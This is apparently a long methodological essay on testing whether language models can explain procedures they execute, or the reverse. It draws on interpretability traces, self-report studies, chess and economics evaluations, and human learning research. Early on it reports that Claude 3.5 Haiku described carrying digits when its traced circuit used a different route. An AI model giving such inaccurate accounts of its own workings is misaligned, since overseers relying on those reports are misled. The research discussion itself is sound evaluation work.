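In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that become active for a recognisable kind of input, and worked out which features affected which others. Given 36 + 59, the model follows two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum and gets something near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The two routes combine to give 95.

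The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a journal citation where the model had to predict the year from the volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that handles 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is not what the tracing had shown.

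The model added correctly, and its reply correctly explains addition, since anybody who follows the school method it gives will get 95. But the reply fails as a self-report because the model had used a different method. To complete the double dissociation, the model would have to add correctly while being unable to give any sound method, whether carrying or estimating. An evaluator who graded the reply against the traced circuit would mistakenly record a case of executing without explaining and conclude that the dissociation was complete.

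The finding still bears on whether explaining and executing are separate abilities. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas it learned to add through whatever circuits training produced. If so, the two abilities have different origins here, even though both answers are right. But the tracing started from the answer, 95, so it gives evidence about how the model added and little evidence about how it composed the explanation.

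### What models can report about themselves

Models can sometimes describe behaviours they were trained only to perform. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices between lotteries, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Another of their models, which learned from examples to write insecure code, could state that its code was insecure.

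Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models, changing only a small part of one layer. The models showed awareness of the habit in 100 per cent of answers for risky choices, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two versions of a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. Many of the questions offered a choice of two words, such as "secure" or "insecure", so a guess would often be right. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the model's activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. A general push towards risk might make a model pick both the risky lottery and the word "risk". If so, picking the word is another instance of the habit and need not involve any knowledge about it.

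An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, also summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, is harder to account for that way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights on the options' attributes. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This comes close to explaining the procedure, because the weights are most of it. The models had practised only executing, so their success counts against the missing half of the double dissociation, in which a model can execute a procedure but not describe it.

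Self-report often fails, though. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models of three sizes various habits, and the models named those habits less than 10 per cent of the time. The team then used many models with known habits to train an *introspection adapter*, a small add-on that makes a model report its habits. On habits that were not in the adapter's training data, the rate rose to 37.7 per cent for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 77.3 per cent for the largest (14 billion). A model's failure to report a habit under ordinary questioning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information. But the adapter changes the model, so its success doesn't show that the original model could have used the information in an answer.

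Researchers have also trained models to report on their own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to say what kind of text activates each of a set of internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model graded the answers against reference descriptions, on a scale up to 100.

| Model giving the description | Score |
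|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, after training | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training (better of two set-ups) | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better on its own features than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the 8B model, did just as well, so resembling the target model may be enough to do well. Other evidence on whether models have special access to themselves is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations of the same answers. However, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how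 random their output is, than at predicting another model's.

The double dissociation doesn't depend on settling whether models have access to their own workings. A model with no such access could still explain long division from what it has read, and a model with perfect access could report a method that works only by luck.

### Narrow training in recipes and chess

People can learn rules that they can't afterwards state, and *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the possibility that models can too. Some models in that study learned hidden logical rules from examples about as well as people did, but this doesn't show whether they could have stated the rules. The most promising way to find out is to study models trained intensively on one task.

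*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) seems at first to show a model following a rule it cannot describe. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. When asked what it would put in a dish, the untrained model avoided all five ingredients 4 per cent of the time, and the trained model about 90 per cent. When asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five on average, and the trained model 0.16. The scores therefore form a crossover, with the trained model better at avoiding the ingredients and the untrained model better at naming them.

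But the two tests reward nearly opposite behaviour, since a model passes the first by never writing "garlic" and the second by writing it. Training seems to have suppressed the words themselves. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model included at least one of the five forbidden words for 93 per cent of dishes before training and 36 per cent after. In a second version, which Agarwal trained with a reward for leaving the words out, that figure fell to 14 per cent and the number of ingredients named as avoided fell to 0.07. The trained model also did well on a question that didn't require the forbidden words. Its account of what it would personally use correctly predicted whether an ingredient would be missing from its recipe for 87.8 per cent of ingredients, compared with 77.4 per cent for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. The untrained model had no ban to report,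 so its 0.48 can't measure knowledge of one.

Chess offers a closer case. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to Leela, a neural network that plays extremely well but produces no words. They compared QUEEN with other models on playing strength and on their written explanations. One measure of the explanations was conceptual coherence, which covers whether an explanation uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly and avoids inventing things.

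| Model | Playing strength (Elo rating) | Conceptual coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 2.16 |

QUEEN is expected to score about 97 per cent in games against Sol, but Sol explains the ideas better. This has the form of a crossover, and describing a fork that isn't on the board is a real error of explanation, unlike Claude's remark about carrying the 1. However, Sol itself judged the explanations. QUEEN's explanations also covered more moves, an average of 30 against Sol's 23.8 (counting each side's moves separately), which gave the judge more to find fault with. The two tied at 3.51 on structural coherence, which measures whether an explanation considers the right alternatives. QUEEN was slightly better at predicting how play would continue, making no mistakes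 in 68.8 per cent of tactical puzzles against 65.1 per cent for Sol. QUEEN's weakness is therefore in naming and using chess concepts, but it can still lay out the moves that justify its choice.

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the weakness to training. QUEEN improved by learning from summaries of its own analyses, which can't teach it to name patterns it has never seen named and may pass invented ones from round to round. Its rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds, so scoring its explanations after each round would show whether they failed to improve as its play did. These explanations would only cover why one move is good in one position, so a separate test would be needed to show whether QUEEN can describe a general procedure for choosing moves.

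Some of what a chess network computes may also be hard to put into words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares two ways of connecting such a network to a language model and finds that the pair performs worse when the network's output arrives as text, a loss the paper calls "verbalization debt". This result gives some reason to expect that a model can do more in chess than it can explain.

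Bad explanations alone don't show that a model can carry out a procedure it cannot describe. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) removed all mention of the chosen move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of endgame puzzles and asked other models to guess it. Llama-3.3-70B guessed 4.7 per cent of the moves from the board alone, 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation and 68 per cent with the full one, so the explanations conveyed little besides the move. But GPT-4.1-mini also executed badly, seldom finding the right move (13 per cent of the time in pawn endings).

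### The four cells of a market study

Average scores don't show how often a correct execution comes with a wrong explanation. To measure that, each response needs one mark for execution and another for explanation. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, used this kind of method to test GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose locations and prices and each customer buys wherever the price plus travel cost is lowest. In one question, the model runs a café and must infer an unseen rival's location and price from six days of its own sales.

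On three of the eight questions, GPT-5.2 gave each response separate marks for identifying the right principle and for executing correctly, which Singh calls declarative and procedural marks. Identifying a principle is a rather thin form of explaining, but the marks show how to count each combination of the two. Each model answered each question three times in each of three wordings, giving 27 responses per prompt type. Under the "separation" prompt, which makes the model state general principles, then derive predictions, then conclude, GPT-5-mini received each mark on 25.9 per cent of its responses. Singh concludes that separation closed the gap, but the results table gives a gap of 14.8 per cent.

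The paper gives no formula for the gap, but the share of responses with the right principle and the wrong execution fits every row. With no special prompt, GPT-5-mini identified the principle in 10 responses and executed correctly in 5, and the reported gap is 29.6 per cent, or 8 responses. The gap can't be the difference between the two rates, because that would be 5 responses. It also can't be the number of mismatches in both directions, because the counts for the two directions must differ by 5, and two whole numbers that differ by 5 can't add up to 8.

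Under separation, 7 of the 27 responses had the right principle and 7 had the right execution. Four had only the right principle, so 7 − 4 = 3 had both, 7 − 3 = 4 had only the right execution, and 27 − 3 − 4 − 4 = 16 had neither.

| | Executed correctly | Executed incorrectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explained correctly** | 3 (both) | 4 (explains only) | 7 |
| **Explained incorrectly** | 4 (executes only) | 16 (neither) | 20 |
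| **Total** | 7 | 20 | 27 |

The rates are equal because the mismatches cancel out. Someone who picked out the eight mismatched responses could present them as a double dissociation in miniature, but random error can produce the same table. Suppose GPT-5-mini has a single ability, so that in each response it either grasps the problem or doesn't. Suppose also that each mark has an independent probability *e* of coming out wrong, through a slip, a lucky guess or a mistake by the judge. A mismatch then occurs when exactly one of the two marks is wrong. The probability of a mismatch in a given direction is *e*(1 − *e*), whether or not the model grasped the problem, so the expected number of responses in each mismatched cell is

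27 × *e*(1 − *e*).

If *e* is 0.18, the expected number of "executes only" responses is 4.0. If the model also grasped three of the 27 problems, the expected counts are 2.8 for both, 4.0 for explains only, 4.0 for executes only and 16.2 for neither, almost exactly what Singh found. If *e* is 0.10, the expected number of "executes only" responses is 2.4, and four or more would still land in that cell by chance about one time in five.

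Across all five types of prompt, the same subtraction gives 28 GPT-5-mini responses that only explain and 12 that only execute, out of 135. Equal error rates would make these counts about equal, so the larger number that only explain suggests a real difference between the tests. A 10 per cent error rate would produce about 12 responses that only execute.

GPT-4.1-mini's results fit this simple picture less well. It executed correctly only once in 135 responses, so its wrong executions can't often have been marked correct by chance. GPT-5-mini may guess correctly more often, or it may sometimes understand a problem but state the principle badly. The table covers only three questions, too few to tell which. If GPT-5-mini can execute something it can't explain, the same mismatch should recur when it answers the same question again, whereas independent errors would vary between attempts.

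## Do the two tests measure the same knowledge, and are they equally hard?

If a model explains well but executes badly, the two tests may just cover different knowledge or differ in difficulty. Psychologists encountered both problems in the 1980s, when they taught healthy people to control a simple simulated system and then asked them how it worked. That research is the closest human precedent for these evaluations.

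### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player decided how many workers to employ, and the aim was to keep the output at a target level. Afterwards the players filled in a questionnaire about how the factory behaved. One equation governed it:

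*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

*W*ₜ is the current workforce in hundreds, *P*ₜ the current output in thousands of tons, and *P*ₜ₋₁ the previous output. Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, and the program replaces any output beyond those limits with the nearest limit. If the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the player employs 800 workers, the output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the program shifts the result up or down by 1,000 tons. The target was 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a hit.

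The equation is short but hard to discover, because the output from a given workforce depends on the previous output. Employing 900 workers produces 9,000 tons if the previous output was 9,000 tons, but 12,000 tons if it was 6,000.

In the first of three experiments, people played two blocks of 30 turns. They hit the target more often in the second block, but their questionnaire scores were no better after it than after the first. In the second experiment, everybody played two sets of turns, and one group received detailed verbal instructions between the sets that amounted to the equation in words. That group scored higher on the questionnaire but controlled the system no better than the other group. This is a double dissociation between two manipulations, since practice improved only control and instruction improved only the answers. It isn't a crossover, because the instructed group had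 also practised and matched the other group at control.

The third experiment makes the separation look less complete. People who received the instructions and had to think aloud as they played did get better at control, whereas thinking aloud without instructions improved neither score. Evidently people could use the knowledge in the instructions, but they didn't until they had to talk through their decisions. *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) suggests that thinking aloud may help by itself, and that earlier studies could have missed this because a graph of the system's behaviour gives players much the same help.

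### Why good controllers gave worse answers

Berry and Broadbent also found that better controllers tended to give worse answers. The ten correlations they calculated between the two scores ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and averaged −0.31. This pattern is closer to a crossover, and researchers took it as a sign of two antagonistic ways of learning, only one of which produces knowledge that people can report.

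Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) later gave a simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. They treated the factory as a table with 12 rows for the previous output and 12 columns for the workforce. Each of the 144 cells holds the next output, and in a typical question the player is given the row and column and has to say what is in the cell. A player who has settled at 9,000 tons with 900 workers sees nearly the same cell on every turn, while one who keeps missing the target sees more of the cells that the questionnaire covers.

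In a test of this, 38 students played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had visited fewer different cells (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had visited more cells answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56 per cent of questions about cells they had visited and 39 per cent of questions about cells they hadn't.

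The correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, which is not reliably below zero. Buchner and colleagues had reason to expect a weak correlation in a mixed group, since people who learn nothing do badly on both tests and people who work out the equation do well on both. A statistical procedure put ten students into a group that fit this description, with a correlation of 0.61, and the other 28 into a group with a correlation of −0.73. Because the procedure sorted students by the same two scores, −0.73 may overstate how strongly the scores were opposed. But it did not use the number of cells visited, and among the 28, students who visited more cells still tended to have worse control and better answers.

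Another experiment showed the limits of this explanation. Giving some students a new target in each of three blocks made them see more of the table than students with a constant target (an average of 39.5 cells against 31.1). They should therefore have answered more of the 24 questions correctly, but they answered fewer (8.2 against 9.7), probably because they had seen too many cells to remember. As Buchner and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation also covers only the negative correlations, not the other dissociations found with these tasks. Similar reasoning could still apply to the effect of practice, since a player learns little about the rest of the table from thirty more turns near 9,000 tons.

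Players may also have relied on knowledge that the questionnaire didn't test. Five of the 38 students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900 to get 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated players who always employed 900 workers. These simulated players hit the target on an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, compared with 7.6 for the students in the first block and 9.1 in the second. The 900-worker rule is easy to state, but a student who used it could do well at control and fail the questionnaire, and would then seem able to execute a procedure but not explain it.

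*Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (Marescaux, 1997) concludes from later studies that people have conscious access to what they learn from the sugar factory task, and that there is little evidence for the strong dissociation first proposed.

### The information and sensitivity criteria

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets out two criteria for showing that people have learned something without being aware of it. The *information criterion* is that the questions used to test awareness must cover the knowledge that drives performance. The *sensitivity criterion* is that those questions must detect that knowledge at least as well as the performance test does.

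A series of experiments from the 1950s fails the information criterion. The experimenter said "umhmm" whenever the subject produced a plural noun, and subjects began to produce more plural nouns without being able to say what the experimenter was rewarding. In 1961 Dulany showed that the subjects had hypothesized that they were rewarded for staying with the same kind of thing. They were wrong, but following this hypothesis still produced plural nouns, because someone who has just said "emeralds" and sticks to jewels will probably say "rubies". The experimenters had therefore asked about a different rule from the one the subjects knew they were following.

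Shanks and St. John also discuss a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, in which a target appeared in one quadrant of a screen. Its position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on four of the previous six. People got faster over thousands of trials, but none could report the rules. To get credit in the interview, a subject had to give a complete sequence of four positions and the position that followed. But the sixth position alone made two quadrants twice as likely as the other two, so a subject could get faster by learning a partial rule that earned no credit in the interview. The interview lacked the screen, the keys and the rapid pace that might have helped subjects remember, so it probably failed the sensitivity criterion as well. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as similar as possible, so that they differ only in their instructions.

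A total score can also hide learning. In *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, Sanderson (1989) ran four experiments on when performance and reportable knowledge dissociate. According to Shanks and St. John, she found that the content of people's reports changed a great deal while their overall accuracy improved only weakly. Beginners start with wrong ideas about a task and may revise them several times before they give more right answers.

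Both criteria apply to the usual way of testing a language model, which is to ask for a textbook account and then set a specific problem. Take the model that explained long division but got the third digit of 86,415 ÷ 37 wrong. To get that digit, the model has to work out how many times 37 goes into 131. The answer is 3, because 4 × 37 is 148, which is too big. In the textbook account, this step is just "divide". It doesn't cover how to choose the digit or how to notice that a digit is too big, and the evaluator didn't ask. The model may therefore have had a single gap in its knowledge that only the division exposed.

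A textbook question also gives full marks for partial knowledge, whereas one wrong digit makes the answer to the division wrong. Lewicki's interview had the opposite fault, giving no credit for partial knowledge. That fault matters when the claim is that a model can execute something it can't explain. A grader using a reference answer may reject an unusual but workable method, just as the sugar factory questionnaire did not allow for "always employ 900 workers". To test that claim, the grader should accept any method that would produce the right results.

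A better explaining question would ask about the specific problem being solved. The evaluator could tell the model that it is dividing 86,415 by 37 and has reached 131, then ask how to choose the next digit and how to check the choice. A good answer would say to take the largest digit whose product with 37 is no more than 131, and to check that the remainder is between 0 and 36. The evaluator shouldn't ask for the digit, because finding it is part of executing. If the model explains this step correctly and still writes 4, it is much harder to attribute the gap between explaining and executing to missing knowledge.

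*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match knowledge on a larger scale. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to write new versions of Korean exam questions that needed the same knowledge but more judgement in applying it. Before writing each version, the model listed the facts and rules behind the original question, how they related to one another, and what was out of scope. With this list, 1.9 per cent of its draft questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4 per cent without it, even though the model was still instructed to keep to the original knowledge. Evaluators could use the same kind of list to write an explaining question and an executing question about one procedure.

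In another version of the test, Kim and colleagues gave the models the relevant facts with each question. Accuracy on the hardest questions still ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Supplying the facts is a useful check because any remaining errors can't come simply from not knowing them.

A model may also reproduce a memorised textbook explanation of long division with little grasp of what the steps require. An evaluator can test for this by changing the procedure slightly. Long division in base eight has the same four steps, but the digits 8 and 9 don't exist and 37 × 3 is 135. A school textbook's explanation would be incomplete because it wouldn't say that carrying and borrowing now happen in eights. Executing also gets harder in base eight, so the evaluator has to give both tests in the new version. If memorised text was inflating the explaining score, that score should fall sharply.

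### One ability can produce a large gap

Even when two tests cover the same knowledge, one may be harder. Suppose a model has a single ability, θ, that it uses for both explaining and executing, and that each test has a difficulty, *b*. A standard formula in educational testing gives the probability of success as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, *b*, the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is −2 for explaining and 1 for executing, executing is the harder test.

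| Ability (θ) | Explaining | Executing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| −2 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 0 | 88% | 27% | 61 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 25 |

The model at θ = 0 looks like a clear case of explaining without executing. A later model at θ = 2, which differs only in general ability, has a much smaller gap, and its developers might wrongly credit a new training method that ties what the model says to what it does. The gap is also small for very weak models, because they fail both tests.

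Which skill improved more between θ = 0 and θ = 2 depends on the scale. In percentage points, executing improved far more, by 46 against 10. In proportional reduction of errors, explaining improved more. Its error rate fell from 12 to 2 per cent, by a factor of about 6.6, while that for executing fell from 73 to 27 per cent, by a factor of 2.7. In *log odds*, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, both improved by exactly 2.

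Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory research. An *interaction* is a case where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as faster forgetting in one condition than in another. Loftus pointed out that psychologists usually assume only that better memory gives a higher score, without knowing how much higher. Rescaling the scores while keeping them in order can therefore remove or reverse an interaction, unless it is a crossover interaction. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of how this problem can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

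The problem is worse with two different tests, because their scores have no common unit. Whether a model seems better at explaining than executing depends on how hard the evaluator made each test. The ranking of two models on the same explaining test doesn't depend on the scale, so a crossover, where one model explains better and the other executes better, is much more informative than a gap between one model's two scores.

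Making the tests equally hard on average is not enough, because tests also differ in *discriminating power*, or how sharply they separate strong subjects from weak ones. The formula can include this by multiplying (θ − *b*) by a number *a*, which is larger for a more discriminating test. For example, suppose both tests have a difficulty of 0, but *a* is 0.5 for explaining and 2 for executing.

| Ability (θ) | Explaining | Executing |
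|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| −1 | 38% | 12% |

The stronger model seems better at executing and the weaker one better at explaining, although each has only one ability and both tests average 50 per cent. Their profiles therefore appear to show opposite weaknesses, but there is no crossover because the stronger model scores higher on both tests.

Loren and Jean Chapman found the same problem in research on schizophrenia. Patients tend to do worse than other people on nearly every task, so researchers look for tasks on which they do especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall beginning to suspect their own findings as well as other people's. A general deficit looks like a specific one when one test has more spread in its scores and higher reliability, meaning that it ranks the same people more consistently. This usually happens when the test's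 questions are of medium difficulty. In their 1973 paper, Chapman and Chapman judged that this artifact affected the majority of such studies, of which several dozen appeared each year. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, extended the warning to any comparison of two groups on an experimental task and a control task.

### Ceilings, guesses and generous graders

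When a test is too easy, nearly everyone scores close to 100 per cent, and the scores no longer reflect real differences. Scores on the definitions in the potemkin study were close to this ceiling.

Ceiling effects also cause problems in the reference group. *Illusions of Normality* reviews reports of brain-damaged patients who have trouble naming living things but not objects, or the reverse. The overwhelming majority of these reports had no control data or used unsuitable data, for example from healthy people who were at ceiling or didn't match the patients. If healthy people name 99 per cent of both animals and tools, their scores can't show that the animals are harder to name, so a patient with a general naming problem may seem to have a special problem with animals. The review doesn't deny that such deficits exist, but it doubts that anyone has convincingly shown a double dissociation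 between them.

Guessing alone can create a gap between the two scores. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of the material. If the explaining test offers two options per question, the model gets those 40 per cent right and half of the rest by chance, for a score of 70. If the executing test requires a written number, guessing adds almost nothing and the model scores 40, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from the format. An evaluator can correct for blind guessing by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the difference between 100 and the chance score, which here gives (70 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 40 per cent. But models rarely guess blindly, and a badly written wrong option may reveal the answer, so it is safer to use the same format for both tests.

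How explanations are graded can matter even more. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models took a graduate economics exam. When the researchers asked for an explanation, 62 per cent of the answers were correct. The reasoning was correct in 58 per cent of responses but coherent in 86 per cent. Models would therefore score 24 percentage points higher on explaining than on executing if explanations were graded for coherence, but 4 points lower if they were graded for correct reasoning.

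The team also added a red herring to each problem. The share of correct answers fell by 13 points and the share with correct reasoning by 12, but coherence fell by only about 1, so a coherence score is a poor way to tell whether the model has been misled. The explanations were of particular answers rather than general procedures, but a lenient grader could cause the same problem with either.

Evaluators should give the two tests in separate conversations, because if one prompt asks for both, the executing score partly reflects the request to explain. On the exam, asking for an explanation raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 62 per cent. Thinking aloud also changed how well people performed in the sugar factory task.

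### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

A child may understand a story but fail a test on it because the question is confusing. Developmental psychologists call such obstacles *task demands*. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, and they distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the same sums into word problems adds a demand that isn't arithmetic.

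Hu and Frank gave 13 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they either asked the model to produce the answer or checked whether it assigned the answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to them. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding versions. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, reliably so for three of the four abilities, and it also shrank as a single 7-billion-parameter model was trained.

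A fixed difference in difficulty can't explain most of this, because Hu and Frank measured three of the four gaps in log odds, where a fixed difference would stay constant. Guessing may explain some of it. A model that knows nothing picks the right answer to a two-option reasoning question half the time, but almost never produces it without seeing the options. That gap is very large in log odds, and it narrows as the model learns. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because it gives 50 per cent accuracy under both methods.

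The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and had no training in following instructions, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems. But the same kind of mistake is still easy to make. If only the executing test requires a strict answer format, or only the explaining test has a long preamble, a model can lose marks for reasons unrelated to the procedure.

### Matching the tests

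The Chapmans' remedy was to match the two tests. The tests should have the same reliability and distribution of scores, and the difficulty of their questions should have the same average, spread and distribution shape. Researchers should establish this using only normal subjects, before they test any patients.

Language models have no normal population, so evaluators have to choose reference models. These should score well below the ceiling and well above chance on both tests. Evaluators would write more questions than they need, give them all to the reference models, and keep two sets with similar difficulty and discriminating power before testing the models they want to compare. The choice of reference models affects which questions are kept, so evaluators should check the match with a second group of reference models.

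Researchers can also match performance on two tasks by giving more practice on the harder one. In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent used two versions of a task in which the player tries to make a simulated person friendly. The person responded to the player's latest move in the easier, immediate version and to the move before it in the harder, delayed version. Hayes and Broadbent gave 30 turns of practice on the immediate version and 50 on the delayed one, which brought performance to about the same level, and then changed the rule. The change did more harm in the delayed version when players could concentrate, but more harm in the immediate version when they had to generate random letters or digits at the same time. Shanks and St. John considered this the only study that came close to showing two learning systems with opposite properties. But Green and Shanks could not replicate it in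 1993, and they suggested that the original sample included people who had learned very little before the rule changed, which can happen even when average scores match.

Kim and colleagues' questions show how hard it is to control difficulty as well as knowledge. The researchers used thirty of their source questions to create new questions at two levels. At the lower level, one rule applies, and the model must judge whether the case meets its condition. At the higher level, several rules compete. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3 per cent at both levels, while A.X K1, a Korean model, fell from 51.7 per cent at the lower level to 21.7 per cent at the higher. This drop alone does not establish that A.X K1 has the knowledge but a special weakness in applying it, because the higher-level questions may also be harder.

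One ability could explain much of this. Across the eight models, log odds fell by an average of 0.67 between levels. If the harder questions had lowered every model's log odds by exactly that much, GPT-6.1 Sol would have scored about 88 per cent at the higher level, less than two of the thirty question sets away from its actual score. A.X K1 would have scored about 35 per cent, about four sets away from its actual score. With so few sets, neither difference is strong evidence of a second ability.

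When selecting questions, Kim and colleagues kept only those that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong, so the final set may reflect that model's particular blind spots, as they acknowledge. They also started from exam questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered incorrectly, and A.X K1 was one of the three. This probably lowers its scores relative to those of models not used in the selection.

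Matching the tests' difficulty also prevents evaluators from discovering whether models in general explain better than they execute. If they adjust the tests until the reference models score 60 per cent on both, they remove any such difference. They can still discover that one model explains better than another and executes worse.

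## Could the gap come from running out of steps, tokens or tools?

Many people who can walk normally can hardly run, yet Chater and Ganis (1991) point out in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that running and walking use the same parts of the body. Running demands more of them, so people who are short of breath or stamina lose the ability to run first. A gap that arises because one task needs more of a single shared resource is a *resource artifact*. A model can explain the Tower of Hanoi in a hundred words, but executing the solution may take a thousand moves, so the gap between its explaining and executing scores could also be a resource artifact.

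A double dissociation seems to rule out a resource artifact. A shortage of breath, for example, can't leave someone able to run but not walk, and Chater and Ganis presume that no such person exists. Running and throwing do dissociate in both directions, because a broken leg prevents running but not throwing, and a broken arm does the reverse. However, this inference depends on assumptions that may not hold for language models.

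### Performance-resource curves

In 1988, Tim Shallice analysed resource artifacts with *performance-resource curves*, which plot task score against the amount of a resource available. In the invented example below, explaining and executing share one resource, and the last two columns show two possible curves for executing.

| Resource available | Explaining | Executing, if it always needs more | Executing, if the curves cross |
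|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 70% | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 20 |

If executing always needs more steps, tokens or tools than explaining, a model with enough to explain but not enough to execute will explain well and execute badly, which is a single dissociation. A shortage can't produce the reverse pattern, because any shortage severe enough to impair explaining would also impair executing.

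The last column shows scores without the assumption that one task always needs more room. Explaining might fail almost completely unless the model has enough room to state the whole method, while a model with very little room might still execute some short problems. Models at 70 and 30 per cent then have the same scores as models B and C in the table of dissociations near the start, which form a double dissociation without a crossover.

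A single resource could produce a crossover only if a score fell as the resource increased. That could happen if extra reasoning sometimes led a model away from a right answer.

The argument also assumes that one number can describe the state of the shared system. Chater and Ganis doubt this even for an AND gate, a simple electronic part that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The gate can break in several ways, and equally severe faults can have very different effects on the circuit around it.

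Researchers can't directly measure how much of a resource a patient has left, so Allen and Cocchini propose plotting the score on one task against the score on the other. Evaluators of language models can set many of the resources themselves, so they can plot the score on each task against the amount of the resource.

### Resources in a language model

A model can run short of output tokens, room in its *context window* (the text it can take in at once), reasoning before it answers, permitted actions, or tools such as a program that runs code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* against treating such quantities as the same. The number of steps is a property of the task, context length is a property of the model, and memory is a property of the system built around the model. For example, software that summarises earlier work can let a model with a short context complete a long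 task.

A run with many steps may be the result of errors rather than their cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

*Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web tasks, measures a performance-resource curve for executing. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 per cent of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps, 59.5 per cent with 150 and 76.5 per cent with 200. At 200 steps, 14.5 per cent of runs still hit the limit. If all of those runs had eventually succeeded, the total would have been 91 per cent, so at least 9 per cent of runs failed for some other reason. Often the agent had collected the information but never wrote the document the task asked for. An evaluator who tested only at 100 steps would have mistaken many failures caused by the step limit for an inability to do the tasks.

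A model may also fail well within its official limits. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B had to report a value from earlier in the prompt, after filler text and a competing value. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, it got 0 of 400 answers right. When the researchers restated the value every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. The usable context for this task was therefore much shorter than the context window.

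### How small errors compound

The Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution in *T* moves is *p*ᵀ.

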